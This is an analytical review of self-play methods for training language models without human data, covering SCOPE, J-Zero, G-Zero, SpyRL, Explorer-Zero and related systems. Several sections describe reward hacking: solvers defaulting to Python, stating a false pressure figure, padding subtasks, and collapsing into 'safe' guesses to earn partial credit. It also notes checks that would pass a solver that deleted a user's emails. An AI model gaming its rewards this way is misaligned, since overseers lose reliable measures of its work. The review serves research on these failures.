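Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write instructions as the proposer and respond to them as the solver. The solver is trained to maximise the score from a fixed reward model and the proposer to minimise it, as in a zero-sum game. With only this reward, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when they didn't ask for code. The researchers therefore gave both roles a second reward, for which a frozen copy of the starting model scores each exchange on seven criteria, such as whether the request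 is clear and whether the user will like the style of the response.

None of the seven points is directly about whether the response is true. After 1,000 training steps, the proposer wrote a task that called for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre tank of air. The solver wrote a "hypothetical design" and stated that the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is actually about 11 times.

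The researchers tested the model on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions to chatbots, and had GPT-4o choose between its responses and the original model's. It won 40.6 per cent of comparisons, nearly the same as the 40.9 per cent won by a model trained on existing instructions. The researchers counted ties separately, so a model no better than the original would win about a third. Adding self-play to ordinary training raised the win rate to 43.1 per cent, with a large gain on conversational requests but a loss on another group of everyday user queries.

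A month later, *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed the outside reward model. One 3-billion-parameter model proposes questions, answers them, and scores both the questions and the answers, using a general marking scheme instead of a rubric for each task. The paper reports an average improvement of 4.54 per cent. The questions cover mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, and most have a right answer, although the system does not use it in training.

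The closest predecessor is POP. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, April 2026) introduced it. POP also has one model write a task from a document, answer it, write a rubric from the document and apply the rubric. The documents are medical articles, book summaries or general web text, depending on the kind of task. The model writes up to 32 answers to each task, plus a reference answer that draws on the document. It is given all of these when it writes the rubric, so that it can choose criteria that separate good answers from bad ones. An answer scores 0, 1 or 2 points on each criterion.

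POP then uses only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation trains the model to make the first more likely relative to the second than it was under the starting model. The researchers discard pairs whose lengths differ by more than 100 words, which controls length without a penalty. They also discard pairs with equal scores, so a rubric that gives every answer the same score adds nothing to training.

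| Test | Base model, before → after | Instruction-tuned model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, 500 questions | 26.7 → 29.6 | 40.4 → 41.1 |
| Creative writing | 42.3 → 44.3 | 59.8 → 62.6 |
| Following exact instructions | 31.8 → 36.7 | 70.3 → 72.3 |
| General requests, win rate against GPT-4 | 12.3 → 16.2 | 50.1 → 53.8 |

These gains are modest. The researchers repeated each evaluation three times, and the smallest gain, 0.8 points on health questions, is less than twice its standard error. They did not train the proposer and ran only one round.

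| System | Date | Who scores the solver | Does the proposer learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Self-Play | September 2025 | Outside reward model, plus the starting model with a general checklist | Yes |
| Multi-Agent Evolve | October 2025 | The model being trained, with a general marking scheme | Yes |
| POP | April 2026 | The starting model, with a rubric for each task | No |
| SCOPE | May 2026 | The starting model, with a rubric for each task | Yes |

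SCOPE's claim to novelty holds only in a narrow form. It appears to be the first to train a proposer and a solver together over several rounds of long-form work with the model's own rubrics as the only measure of quality. Language Self-Play had already trained on open-ended requests without a set of prompts, and POP had used rubrics that the model wrote from hidden documents. POP appeared only about a month before SCOPE, so the two teams probably worked independently. If so, POP somewhat supports the basic idea, though it is not a replication of SCOPE.

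### What the benchmark scores measure

The language model GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers on all eight of SCOPE's open-ended benchmarks. It comes from a different developer than the trained models, so the solver could not have learned its quirks. But if language models in general overrate certain kinds of answers, the same error would affect both training and testing.

Mahmoud and colleagues observed this problem in practice. Even when they trained a model with their stronger judge, leading models preferred its answers only when grading with a rubric, and preferred the untrained model's answers when judging overall quality without one. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. SCOPE's length penalty may limit this problem, but several of its benchmarks also use rubrics, so a gain on those could hide a loss elsewhere.

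Scores also depend heavily on the grader and the test set-up. Before training, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model scored 16.1 on HealthBench in SCOPE's tests and 40.4 in POP's. The two teams used different graders and different samples of questions, and SCOPE's models also had to search. Scores from different papers therefore cannot be compared, and a difference of one or two points within a paper may depend on the grader.

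The short factual questions provide firmer evidence because they have known answers. A language model graded these too, but it only had to decide whether a response matched the known answer. SCOPE's gains of 7.8 to 13.8 points on these questions are good evidence that the solver got better at finding facts, but they don't show much about whether its essays improved.

People could settle that by comparing essays from before and after training, but Kwan and colleagues report no human ratings, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication. For now, it is reasonable to believe that SCOPE improves research-style answers, where the gains are largest, and to be less sure about planning and creative writing.

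"Data-free" needs the same qualification as Absolute Zero's "zero data", and SCOPE also draws on an encyclopedia that people wrote and checked.

SCOPE's tasks are short, too. Each search returns at most 500 tokens of text, and the reward begins to fall once an answer passes 1,024 tokens (roughly 800 words). An attempt probably takes the model a few minutes. The heat-pump study would need many more sources, a spreadsheet and a much longer report.

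A longer limit alone would not make the method work for such a study. A judge could read a finished study from a consultancy's archive and write criteria about its sales figures and competitors, which a good new study should also contain, but it could not treat the demand forecast the same way. If a criterion required the archived forecast, a solver with a different and better-argued one would lose the mark. If it required only "a well-supported forecast", the judge would have to decide whether the support was good. General criteria of this kind made the smallest model's rubrics so easy to satisfy.

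## J-Zero: training the judge along with the proposer and solver

A frozen judge, such as SCOPE's, can teach the solver only the distinctions the judge already makes. If it gives a competent demand forecast and an excellent one the same score, the solver learns nothing from the difference. The obvious remedy is to keep training the judge, but in a closed loop the easiest training data to find are the judge's own verdicts. Training it to prefer the answers it already scored highly may only reinforce its mistakes.

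J-Zero, released by Chu and colleagues in August 2026, uses two kinds of answer pairs in which one answer can be assumed to be better without using the judge. It assumes that the solver answers a task better than the proposer does, and that an answer assembled from several subtasks is better than one written in a single pass.

### Three models in one loop

The proposer and solver start from the same base model, and the judge starts from a separate reward model. In each round, the proposer trains for 5 steps, then the solver for 15, then the judge for 8.

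The judge gives every answer a raw score, which the software converts to a number between 0 and 1 and uses as the solver's reward. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's mean score, less a penalty for repetition. Unlike in SCOPE, the proposer's reward doesn't fall to zero when the solver fails completely, so an impossible request can earn the maximum.

J-Zero limits the damage with a gate. After training the proposer, it collects a large pool of the proposer's tasks and keeps those on which the solver's scores vary most. This removes impossible tasks on which every attempt scores near zero, as well as tasks on which every attempt scores 0.5, which SCOPE's filter would accept. But the gate protects only the solver, because the proposer still receives its reward for the impossible tasks.

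The judge then trains on other tasks from the proposer, with equal numbers of two kinds of pair:

- For a *role pair*, the solver and the proposer both answer the task. The solver's answer counts as better, because only the solver has trained to answer tasks.
- For an *amplification pair*, the proposer splits the task into three to five subtasks, the solver answers each one, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's single-pass answer.

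### Learning from one pair

The judge learns by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, a standard formula for learning from comparisons. If *J* is the judge's raw score, y⁺ the answer assumed to be better and y⁻ the other one, then

loss = −log σ(J(y⁺) − J(y⁻)), where σ(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The function σ turns the difference in scores into the probability that the judge gives to the assumed order.

One of J-Zero's tasks was to write a marketing plan for a three-month-old coffee shop. Suppose the judge gives the single-pass plan 1.2 and the assembled plan 0.7. The difference is −0.5, so the judge gives the assumed order, in which the assembled plan is better, a probability of 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises the assembled plan's score and lowers the other's, with a gradient proportional to 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. If the assembled plan's score rises to 1.5 and the other's falls to 0.5, the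 loss falls to 0.31 and the 0.62 falls to 0.27.

The formula treats the assumed order as a fact. If the single-pass plan was better, the judge was right and the update makes the judge worse. The more confident the judge was in the correct order, the more strongly the update pushes it toward the wrong one.

### Ten rounds of improvement

Chu and colleagues tested two Qwen3 base models, which had not been trained as chat assistants. They used eleven benchmarks with checkable answers and three open-ended ones that language models graded.

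| Starting model | Tests | Before | R-Zero | J-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Verifiable | 44.9 | 49.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Open-ended | 9.6 | 12.7 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Verifiable | 50.7 | 55.0 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Open-ended | 13.2 | 15.5 | 23.4 |

The paper's headline result is that J-Zero beat R-Zero, the stronger of the two rival systems tested, by an average of 4.2 points on verifiable tasks and 8.0 on open-ended ones. About two-thirds of J-Zero's open-ended improvement over the base models came from AlpacaEval, where the smaller model's score rose from 6.2 to 28.6. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of requests, the same model's average rose only from 1.7 to 3.5.

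Some of the AlpacaEval gain may come simply from learning to respond like an assistant. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been trained to do so, the open-ended average rose only from 17.0 to 17.3, while the verifiable average rose from 44.1 to 46.0. J-Zero presents these results as a sign that the method works with other model families, but they are very weak evidence of that for open-ended tasks.

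With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, J-Zero was still improving in round ten, when the experiment ended. Both rival methods peaked in round two. The researchers used the benchmarks to decide when to stop each method, so someone without test answers would have found it harder to know when to stop. Ten rounds are only 150 solver steps, which may be too few for a slow form of reward hacking to appear.

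### What the changing judge contributed

To test whether training the judge mattered, Chu and colleagues repeated the run on the smaller Qwen model with a frozen judge and with each kind of pair alone.

| Judge's training | Verifiable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen judge) | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Role pairs only | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| Amplification pairs only | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| Both kinds | 54.4 | 20.8 |

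The run with the frozen judge improved about as fast as the run with the trained judge for three rounds and then levelled off, as would be expected if the frozen judge's feedback could no longer improve the solver. Training the judge added 1.7 points on verifiable tasks and 4.4 on open-ended ones.

With its judge frozen, J-Zero still beat R-Zero by 3.1 points on verifiable tasks and 3.7 on open-ended ones. So about two-thirds of its full lead on verifiable tasks, and nearly half on open-ended ones, came without training the judge. The frozen judge is Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that another team had trained on preferences curated by people and AI systems. J-Zero's "zero data" loop therefore starts with a great deal of information about which answers people like, which R-Zero did not have.

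The open-ended score was 19.6 with a frozen 3-billion-parameter version of Skywork's model as the judge, compared with 16.4 with the frozen 8-billion-parameter version. This complicates the idea of a ceiling, because a weaker judge would normally set a lower one. Training the smaller judge added 2.8 points on open-ended tasks but only 0.6 on verifiable ones. The paper reports no repeated runs, so chance may explain some of these differences.

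The best evidence for co-training is the judge's own improvement on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models. Over the ten rounds, its average accuracy rose from 92.6 to 94.0 per cent, and its accuracy on the hard pairs, where the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one, rose from 85.1 to 89.9 per cent. Style misled the judge less often after training, whereas one would expect the opposite if the judge had been entrenching its errors.

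### When the assumed orders fail

Chu and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, to compare the answers in the judge's training pairs. For role pairs, it agreed with the assumed order 87.9 per cent of the time in the first round, but agreement later fell to about 66 per cent. For amplification pairs, agreement was only 21.1 per cent in the first round, passed 50 per cent in round four and later reached 70 to 80 per cent. These figures exclude ties.

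J-Zero describes the two kinds of pair as complementary, since one is reliable early and the other late, but the judge trains on equal numbers of both throughout. In the first round, only about 55 per cent of the labels it trains on would have been right by Opus's standard, barely better than chance. Waiting until round four to add the amplification pairs would avoid this, but choosing that round requires an outside judge.

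It is also puzzling that training the judge on amplification pairs alone worked better than freezing it, since most of those pairs were ordered the wrong way for three rounds. The later pairs may have corrected the effect of the earlier ones, or Opus and the models that graded the benchmarks may prefer different things.

The researchers attribute the decline in role pairs to harder tasks, on which both models write poor answers. Role pairs could also reinforce the judge's biases, because the solver becomes better than the proposer by training on the judge's scores. If the judge overrates headings, the solver will add headings and the proposer will not, and the role pair will then train the judge to prefer the answer with headings. The label therefore depends on the judge's earlier scores, even though it doesn't depend on the judge's score for that pair. The RM-Bench results suggest that this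 was not a serious problem within ten rounds.

Amplification pairs can fail because the parts don't fit together. In the coffee shop example, the first subtask was to define what made the shop distinctive, and the third was to set prices that reflected it. The solver answered each subtask without seeing its other answers, so the prices could reflect a different idea of the shop. In another example, the proposer split a character sketch into appearance, age and status, personality, backstory, and "tone and style". Tone and style are qualities of the whole text, so the solver has nothing separate to write for that subtask.

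### G-Zero: comparing answers with and without a hint

The other rival in J-Zero's tests has no judge at all. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, have the proposer write a task together with a short hint, such as what to include or what tone to take. The solver answers the task without the hint, and the software measures how much the hint would have changed that answer:

δ = average over tokens of [log P(token without hint) − log P(token with hint)]

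δ is zero if the hint makes no difference, and log 2, or about 0.69, if the hint halves the probability of every token. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated tasks. The idea is that a hint changes the answer most when the task is hard and the hint supplies something the solver lacks.

The solver then writes one answer with the hint and one without. Direct preference optimisation, which POP also uses, trains the solver to make the hinted answer more likely relative to the other. The solver doesn't see the hint when it is tested, so it has to learn to apply the hint's advice without it.

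The proposer is trained to produce a large δ, but the solver trains only on the half of the pairs with the smallest δ. A large δ may mean that the hint gave away the answer, and very different answers can also make training unstable. In the remaining pairs, the average δ for each type of task was between 0.04 and 0.06, so the hint typically made a token only about 5 per cent less likely. The filter helped only slightly. After one round, the average benchmark score was 35.0 with the filter and 34.7 without it.

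After two rounds, the average of seven scores rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, and from 42.8 to 43.9 for a Llama model already trained as an assistant. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended test, Llama's score rose from 24.1 to 27.9, but Qwen's fell from 8.9 to 8.5. Qwen gained most in mathematics, although more than 70 per cent of the training pairs were advice, writing and other non-technical tasks. Huang and colleagues think that the solver learned to structure its answers and that this carried over to mathematics. In J-Zero's tests, G-Zero raised the open-ended averages of the two Qwen models by 1.3 and 2.1 points.

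The weakness of δ is that it measures any change, including one for the worse. For example, a hint to answer in French would make nearly every English token improbable and produce a very large δ. The proposer is instructed to write helpful hints, and the filter removes the largest shifts, but the training loop never checks whether the hinted answer is better. The paper doesn't report how often the hinted answer is better, while J-Zero does report this figure for its own pairs.

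Huang and colleagues do prove a guarantee for a simplified version. If the tasks cover enough ground, the best solver produced over the rounds falls short of the ideal one by at most roughly

ε + √η

where ε shrinks with more data and η measures the errors from wrongly ordered pairs. The proof therefore starts from the assumption that most hints help. More data cannot make up for hints that regularly mislead.

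### SpyRL: a hidden identity as the known answer

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds a game around the open-ended task so that one question about the game has a known answer. The system, SpyRL, has five players, all run by the model being trained. In the summarising game, four players receive a complete government report, and the fifth, the spy, receives the same report with one continuous 20 per cent section masked. All five write a summary, read everyone's summaries and vote on who the spy is. The software can check every vote because it assigned the spy.

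A correct vote earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive. If *m* is a player's number of votes and m̄ is the average for the four players who are not the spy, then

spy's reward = −β(m_spy − m̄)

another writer's reward = (β ÷ 4)(m_spy − m̄) − λ(m − m̄)

Suppose the constants β and λ are both 1, and the spy gets three of the five votes. Another player, Anna, gets the remaining two, so m̄ is 0.5.

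| Player | Votes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spy | 3 | −2.5 |
| Anna | 2 | −0.875 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | +1.125 |

The rewards add up to zero. Anna had the whole report but loses points because her summary looked as if she hadn't. The software then subtracts the usual reward for each role, so that the spy isn't penalised for having the harder job. With this correction, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average on seven reasoning benchmarks rose from 41.4 to 50.4, whereas without it the average fell to 37.5.

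Like J-Zero, SpyRL alternates between training its evaluators (the voters) and the models they evaluate (the writers). It trains the voters until they are right about 90 per cent of the time, then trains the writers until the voters are wrong about 40 per cent of the time. When Wang and colleagues froze the voters, accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems levelled off at about 72 per cent, compared with 79.5 per cent when both were trained in turn. When both were trained at once, accuracy fell from 68.2 to 53.1 per cent. Training the evaluator therefore helped in two quite different systems, but the timing of the updates matters.

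SpyRL also did well on open-ended work. With GPT-4o as the judge, its summaries beat the untrained model's in about three-quarters of comparisons, and its stories did so in 75 to 81 per cent. More convincingly, ten PhD students ranked anonymous stories written by four versions of the smaller model for 400 prompts. They ranked SpyRL's story above the untrained model's for 80 per cent of the prompts in one collection and 85 per cent in the other. Only one student ranked each set of stories, so the study can't show how much readers agree. Still, SCOPE and J-Zero report no human ratings of this kind.

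In another comparison, SpyRL's stories won 48 to 49 per cent of the time against those of a model trained on rubric scores from GPT-4o. SpyRL therefore did about as well as training with a strong outside judge, without the roughly $900 the judge cost.

### What a vote measures

SpyRL makes the spy's identity verifiable, so the voters get an exact reward. But the writers' reward depends on the voters' opinions, and the paper's pseudocode labels it "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors".

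Those opinions are partly judgements of quality. In the story game, voters are instructed to look for shallow content, weak storytelling and low creativity. Wang and colleagues show that players with more votes also received worse quality rankings from GPT-4o, over 100 games for stories and summaries. This supports using votes as a reward, but for stories some of the agreement between votes and rankings comes from the voting instructions.

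The story game may also be easier than the paper suggests. In the main text, the spy sees a prompt with 20 per cent masked, but in the printed instructions it sees no prompt at all. A spy with no prompt could give itself away by writing about the wrong subject, which would reveal little about how well it writes.

A game of this kind can miss errors that the informed players share. If all four misread a table in the same way, none stands out, and a correct summary might even attract suspicion. R-Zero's majority vote has the same problem. How much a model improves also depends on the task used in the game. A model trained on the mathematics version won only 40.9 per cent of writing comparisons against the same model before training.

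For the heat-pump study, the software could hide the Polish subsidies section of the client's brief from one player. Voters would probably notice a study that ignored subsidies, but they would learn much less about whether the four complete studies had forecast demand sensibly.

### Iterated amplification and long work

J-Zero takes its amplification pairs from iterated amplification, an older proposal for supervising work too large for one person to do or judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a person who answers a difficult question with the help of several copies of a model. The person asks a subquestion, reads the model's answer, asks another, and then combines the answers. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly. This makes it a better assistant, so the person and the copies can answer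 harder questions together, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaZero's network learns from its search in a similar way, but the rules of Go define success. In iterated amplification, the only guide is how a person divides the question and combines the answers, so Christiano and colleagues insist that a person must take part.

J-Zero gives that job to the proposer. It also uses the combined answers to train a judge instead of the solver, which is close to what Christiano and colleagues expected for many real applications. The proposer writes all the subtasks before the solver answers any of them, whereas the person in the original method could use each answer to choose the next subquestion.

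The 2018 experiments used five computational puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. But the puzzles split into exact parts, and Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can split real-world tasks in this way.

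For the heat-pump study, the proposer could easily list the parts (demand, regulation, competitors, costs and a recommendation), but combining them is harder. The demand forecast might assume a subsidy that, according to the section on regulation, ended last year. Someone then has to notice the conflict, redo the forecast, and change the costs and perhaps the recommendation. J-Zero's proposer has instructions to resolve contradictions, but it combines the answers in one pass and cannot send a part back to be redone.

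Small errors also add up. If a study has 30 parts and each is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 30 will be right only about 21 per cent of the time. An assembled study would reliably beat a single-pass one only if the proposer caught many of these errors, and catching them takes much of the judgement that the training is supposed to produce. The judge would also have to compare two complete studies, but J-Zero's judge reads at most 8,192 tokens.

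Even on J-Zero's much shorter tasks, assembled answers lost nearly four in five comparisons until the solver improved. If a solver new to market studies started out the same way, its assembled studies might lose about as often, and the first rounds of training would teach the judge to prefer the worse study.

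## Explorer-Zero: long interactive tasks checked by saved states

Explorer-Zero, which Liu, Belli and colleagues released in October 2026, adapts Alice and Bob's game to language-model agents that act over many steps. As in that game, the state the proposer reaches becomes the answer key, so no judge is needed. The proposer also saves intermediate states, so the solver can earn credit for completing part of the task.

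The researchers used three simulated environments. ALFWorld is a household described in text, where an agent might cool a plate in the fridge and put it in a cabinet. ScienceWorld is a similar house for simple experiments, such as boiling a substance. AppWorld imitates apps such as Spotify, Gmail and Amazon, which the agent operates by writing short Python snippets.

### From exploration to a task

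The proposer starts without a task. It explores the environment, declares a task it could do, and does it. When it completes a meaningful part, it can record a *subtask*, and the software saves the current state. At the end, it submits a description of the whole task and the software saves the final state. The software then resets the environment and gives the solver only the description.

In one AppWorld example, the proposer logged in to Spotify, looked through the user's liked songs and playlists, created a playlist called "Evening Reflections: Melancholic Melodies", and added four songs. Its final description gave the titles of the playlist and all four songs, so the solver had one definite result to reach.

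The software compares what has changed since the start. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, it treats objects of the same type as interchangeable, so any apple counts. In AppWorld, it checks only applications that the proposer changed and the description mentions, so a solver that made the right playlist but also deleted the user's emails would pass. For subtasks that change nothing, such as looking up an address, the solver has to make the same request as the proposer and get the same value back.

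The proposer also made two mistakes in the playlist example. It recorded logging in as a subtask, although its instructions ruled that out, and the gate did not catch this. It described another subtask as creating the playlist and adding songs, but recorded it before adding any, so an empty playlist would earn credit for it. The example is also less open-ended than it looks, because choosing songs to suit a mood takes taste, but the proposer made that choice and left the solver to reproduce it.

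### The two rewards

The solver's reward is 1 if its final state matches the proposer's. Otherwise, the reward is the share of subtasks whose saved states the solver reached at any point, in any order. If the proposer recorded no subtasks, a failed attempt earns 0.

A valid proposal earns

1 − |2*s* − 1| + 0.3*K* + 0.3*A*

where *s* is the solve rate over eight attempts, *K* is the number of distinct subtasks and *A* is the number of different kinds of action the proposer used. In AppWorld, *A* counts applications. The first part is R-Zero's difficulty reward, and the other two encourage tasks with several parts and varied actions. An invalid proposal earns 0.

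Suppose three of eight attempts succeed at a task with two subtasks and two applications. The proposer's reward is 0.75 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.95. If all eight attempts fail at a task with four subtasks and three applications, the reward is higher, at 0 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1. The bonuses can therefore outweigh the difficulty reward. As with Alice, though, the proposer cannot get any reward for an impossible task.

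The proposer could still pad the task with pointless subtasks. The software treats two subtasks as duplicates only if they record the same change and their descriptions share most of their words, so a reworded duplicate would earn a second bonus. Liu and colleagues looked for padding in AppWorld by tracing which of the proposer's steps contributed to its final task. A larger share of steps contributed with subtask rewards than without them, which suggests padding was not a serious problem in these runs.

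### When a pass/fail reward gives no signal

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a pass/fail reward gives all *n* attempts the same score, and so gives GRPO no signal, with probability

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

If a solver has a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt, the chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92 per cent. Explorer-Zero trains its solver on groups of 16 attempts, which lowers that chance to 85 per cent. Bringing it below 5 per cent would take 299 attempts at every task.

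Subtask rewards can separate one failed attempt from another. If all the attempts fail, the group gives no signal only when every attempt has completed the same number of subtasks. Let *qⱼ* be the share of failures that complete exactly *j* subtasks. The chance of no signal is then the sum of *qⱼ*ⁿ over all values of *j*. If failures split evenly among zero, one and two subtasks, eight failed attempts give no signal with probability

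3 × (1/3)⁸ ≈ 0.0005

or about 0.05 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a pass/fail reward.

An even split is a favourable assumption. If 90 per cent of failures complete no subtasks, 8 per cent complete one and 2 per cent complete two, the chance of no signal is 43 per cent. If the solver never reaches the first saved state, subtasks do not help.

Partial credit can even remove the training signal. An attempt that completes every subtask but doesn't reach the required final state earns 1, the same as a success. Suppose all eight attempts complete every subtask and four of them finish the task. A pass/fail reward would give GRPO its strongest signal, but with partial credit all eight scores are equal, so GRPO gets no signal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in an appendix. Capping partial credit below 1 would prevent it.

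GRPO also rescales each group's scores, so a little partial credit can have a large effect. Suppose four attempts all fail, but one completes one of three subtasks and the others complete none. The rewards are 1/3, 0, 0 and 0, which give an advantage of +1.73 for the first attempt and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as if the first had finished the task. This large update is useful if the subtask is real progress, but GRPO makes the same update if the subtask is worthless.

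### Saved states and written tests

*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system in which the proposer writes a test for each task. The proposer, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that does not learn, tries out the available tools, then writes an instruction, a Python function that checks the result, an example solution and three examples of failure. Software keeps the task only if the function accepts the solution and rejects all three failures.

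When the only requirement was a function that would run, 47.7 per cent of proposals passed. This fell to 9.5 per cent when the function also had to accept the example solution, and to 5.2 per cent when it also had to reject the failures. Training on 800 surviving tasks raised the same model's average success rate on four sets of tool-use tasks from 12.0 to 23.5 per cent.

One of the researchers then read 50 attempts to check the tests' scoring. The tests had wrongly failed many attempts but wrongly passed none. The wrong failures usually happened because the instruction left something out. For example, "Help me return one of my latest orders" does not specify which order, so a solver could reasonably return one the test didn't expect. In the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained only on successful attempts, so those wrongly marked as failures were just left out. GRPO also uses failed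 attempts, so it could train the solver to avoid reasonable actions.

More recent models also write tests that are too strict. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write a test for each of 222 tasks, then ran the tests on solutions known to be right or wrong. On tasks that depend on the state of an environment, including some from AppWorld, the tests accepted only 27.7 per cent of valid solutions on average. One test for a banking task rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup.

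In the records Yin and colleagues analysed, roughly nine in ten wrong rejections came from tests that rejected every solution. The filter in Self-Challenging Agents would remove those tests, since the example solution has to pass each test that is kept. A test that accepts the example but rejects every other valid approach would still get through.

Checking the saved final state avoids the banking error, because a harmless lookup does not change the environment. It does not help with vague instructions. For example, the proposer and solver might return different orders, and their final states would not match.

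### Results in three environments

The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, as measured by each benchmark's own tests. The ALFWorld and ScienceWorld agents have 4 billion parameters, and the AppWorld agent has 30 billion. The version of R-Zero in the table treats the most common final state among the solver's attempts as correct.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
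| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging Agents | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Explorer-Zero did best among the methods that used no human-written tasks. On AppWorld, it came within three points of training on human-written tasks (59.67 against 62.65 per cent), which is impressive given that AppWorld's developers reported five months of human effort to generate its data. The gap was 6.7 points on ScienceWorld and 10.6 on ALFWorld. The AppWorld agent was also inconsistent, completing every variant in only 39.3 per cent of scenarios.

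Training with Explorer-Zero before training on human-written tasks gave the best results, including a gain of 13.6 points on ScienceWorld. But the combined method had 200 steps of self-play on top of the 150 steps on human-written tasks, so some of that gain may come from the extra training.

The researchers also tested simpler versions. The one-shot proposer writes a task without exploring, and the most common final state among the solver's attempts serves as the answer. The interactive proposer explores, does the task and saves the final state, but the solver gets no partial credit. The ALFWorld scores in this comparison come from a different set of test tasks.

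| Version | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot proposer | 59.3 | 4.8 | 29.5 |
| Interactive proposer | 65.7 | 24.7 | 45.8 |
| With subtasks (full system) | 84.3 | 42.9 | 59.7 |

Exploring made a large difference on ScienceWorld and AppWorld, and subtasks added 14 to 19 points on every benchmark. Without subtasks, Explorer-Zero did worse on ScienceWorld and AppWorld than Self-Challenging Agents, whose proposer writes its own tests. So saving the final state does not by itself explain Explorer-Zero's lead over that method.

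The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from partial credit, because adding subtasks changes both the solver's reward and the tasks the proposer writes. To separate these effects, the researchers would have to train solvers with and without partial credit on the same tasks. Some evidence does favour partial credit. By the end of training on AppWorld, 22 per cent of the solver's attempts earned nothing, compared with 39 per cent without subtasks, and adding subtasks helped most on the most complex test tasks.

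### When partial credit rewards wrong answers

Partial credit worked badly in *PhysEvolve* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which trains an 8-billion-parameter model that can interpret video to predict physical events. As proposer, the model writes a program for a small scene, such as balls rolling towards pits, and a physics simulator runs it. As solver, the model answers a question about the resulting video.

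Explorer-Zero starts with a simple baseline in which the solver predicts quantities and earns more reward for closer answers. Over 100 rounds, the solver earned substantial rewards but was almost never right.

| What the solver predicts | Mean reward | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| What happens next | 0.373 | 0% |
| How the scene began | 0.664 | 6.6% |
| A physical property | 0.787 | 5.4% |

The solver's accuracy was low, which might be acceptable on its own because a continuous quantity is hard to match exactly, but the solver had also fallen into giving safe answers. It answered 746 times that an object had started at rest, and 145 times it chose the middle value from a range of possible properties. Both answers tend to be fairly close whatever happens in the video.

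The partial credit also distorted the proposer's difficulty reward, which was highest when the solver's mean reward was one half. A task that the solver never got right could still have a mean reward of 0.373, which gives a difficulty reward of 0.75. With exact scoring, the same task would get 0.

PhysEvolve itself uses multiple-choice questions with exact answers. For example, a question can be about which pit a ball would have fallen into without a wall, and the simulator can find the answer by running the scene again with the wall removed. PhysEvolve drops questions where the outcome is too close to call. Accuracy on questions about thrown objects rose from 46.1 to 54.9 per cent, while the simple version scored 45.9.

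This comparison cannot show how much harm the partial credit did, because PhysEvolve also added the second simulation and the questions that depend on it. On CausalPhys, a benchmark of real videos, the simple version scored higher than PhysEvolve, at 55.8 per cent compared with 54.5. The untrained model scored 53.9. Hu and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

The main difference from Explorer-Zero is that a solver can earn some reward without making progress, because a guess of "at rest" is usually close enough. In Explorer-Zero, a solver that does nothing completes no subtasks, and nearly cooling the plate earns the same as not touching it. The difficulty part of the proposer's reward also counts only finished tasks, so partial credit cannot make an unsolved task look moderately hard.

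Partial credit is therefore most useful when it requires progress towards the goal and finishing the task still earns more reward. Explorer-Zero can fail on both conditions, because logging in can count as a subtask and completing every subtask can earn as much as finishing the task. These weaknesses did little visible damage in the reported runs, which gave the solver at most 200 training steps. A longer run would give the solver more chances to exploit them.

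### How long the tasks are

Liu and colleagues call these tasks "long-horizon", but the solver has at most 30 turns in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and 40 in AppWorld. A turn is usually one command or one short piece of code. The plate-cooling task took the proposer eight turns, including one to record a subtask. Self-Challenging Agents allows only 15 steps.

Training made the proposer's AppWorld tasks somewhat longer. The proposer spent about seven turns carrying out a task at first and ten by the end, while its exploration fell from 14 turns to seven. The tasks also came to depend more on information from earlier steps. However, the share involving more than one application fell from 27 to 18 per cent, even though the proposer's reward included a bonus for using more applications.

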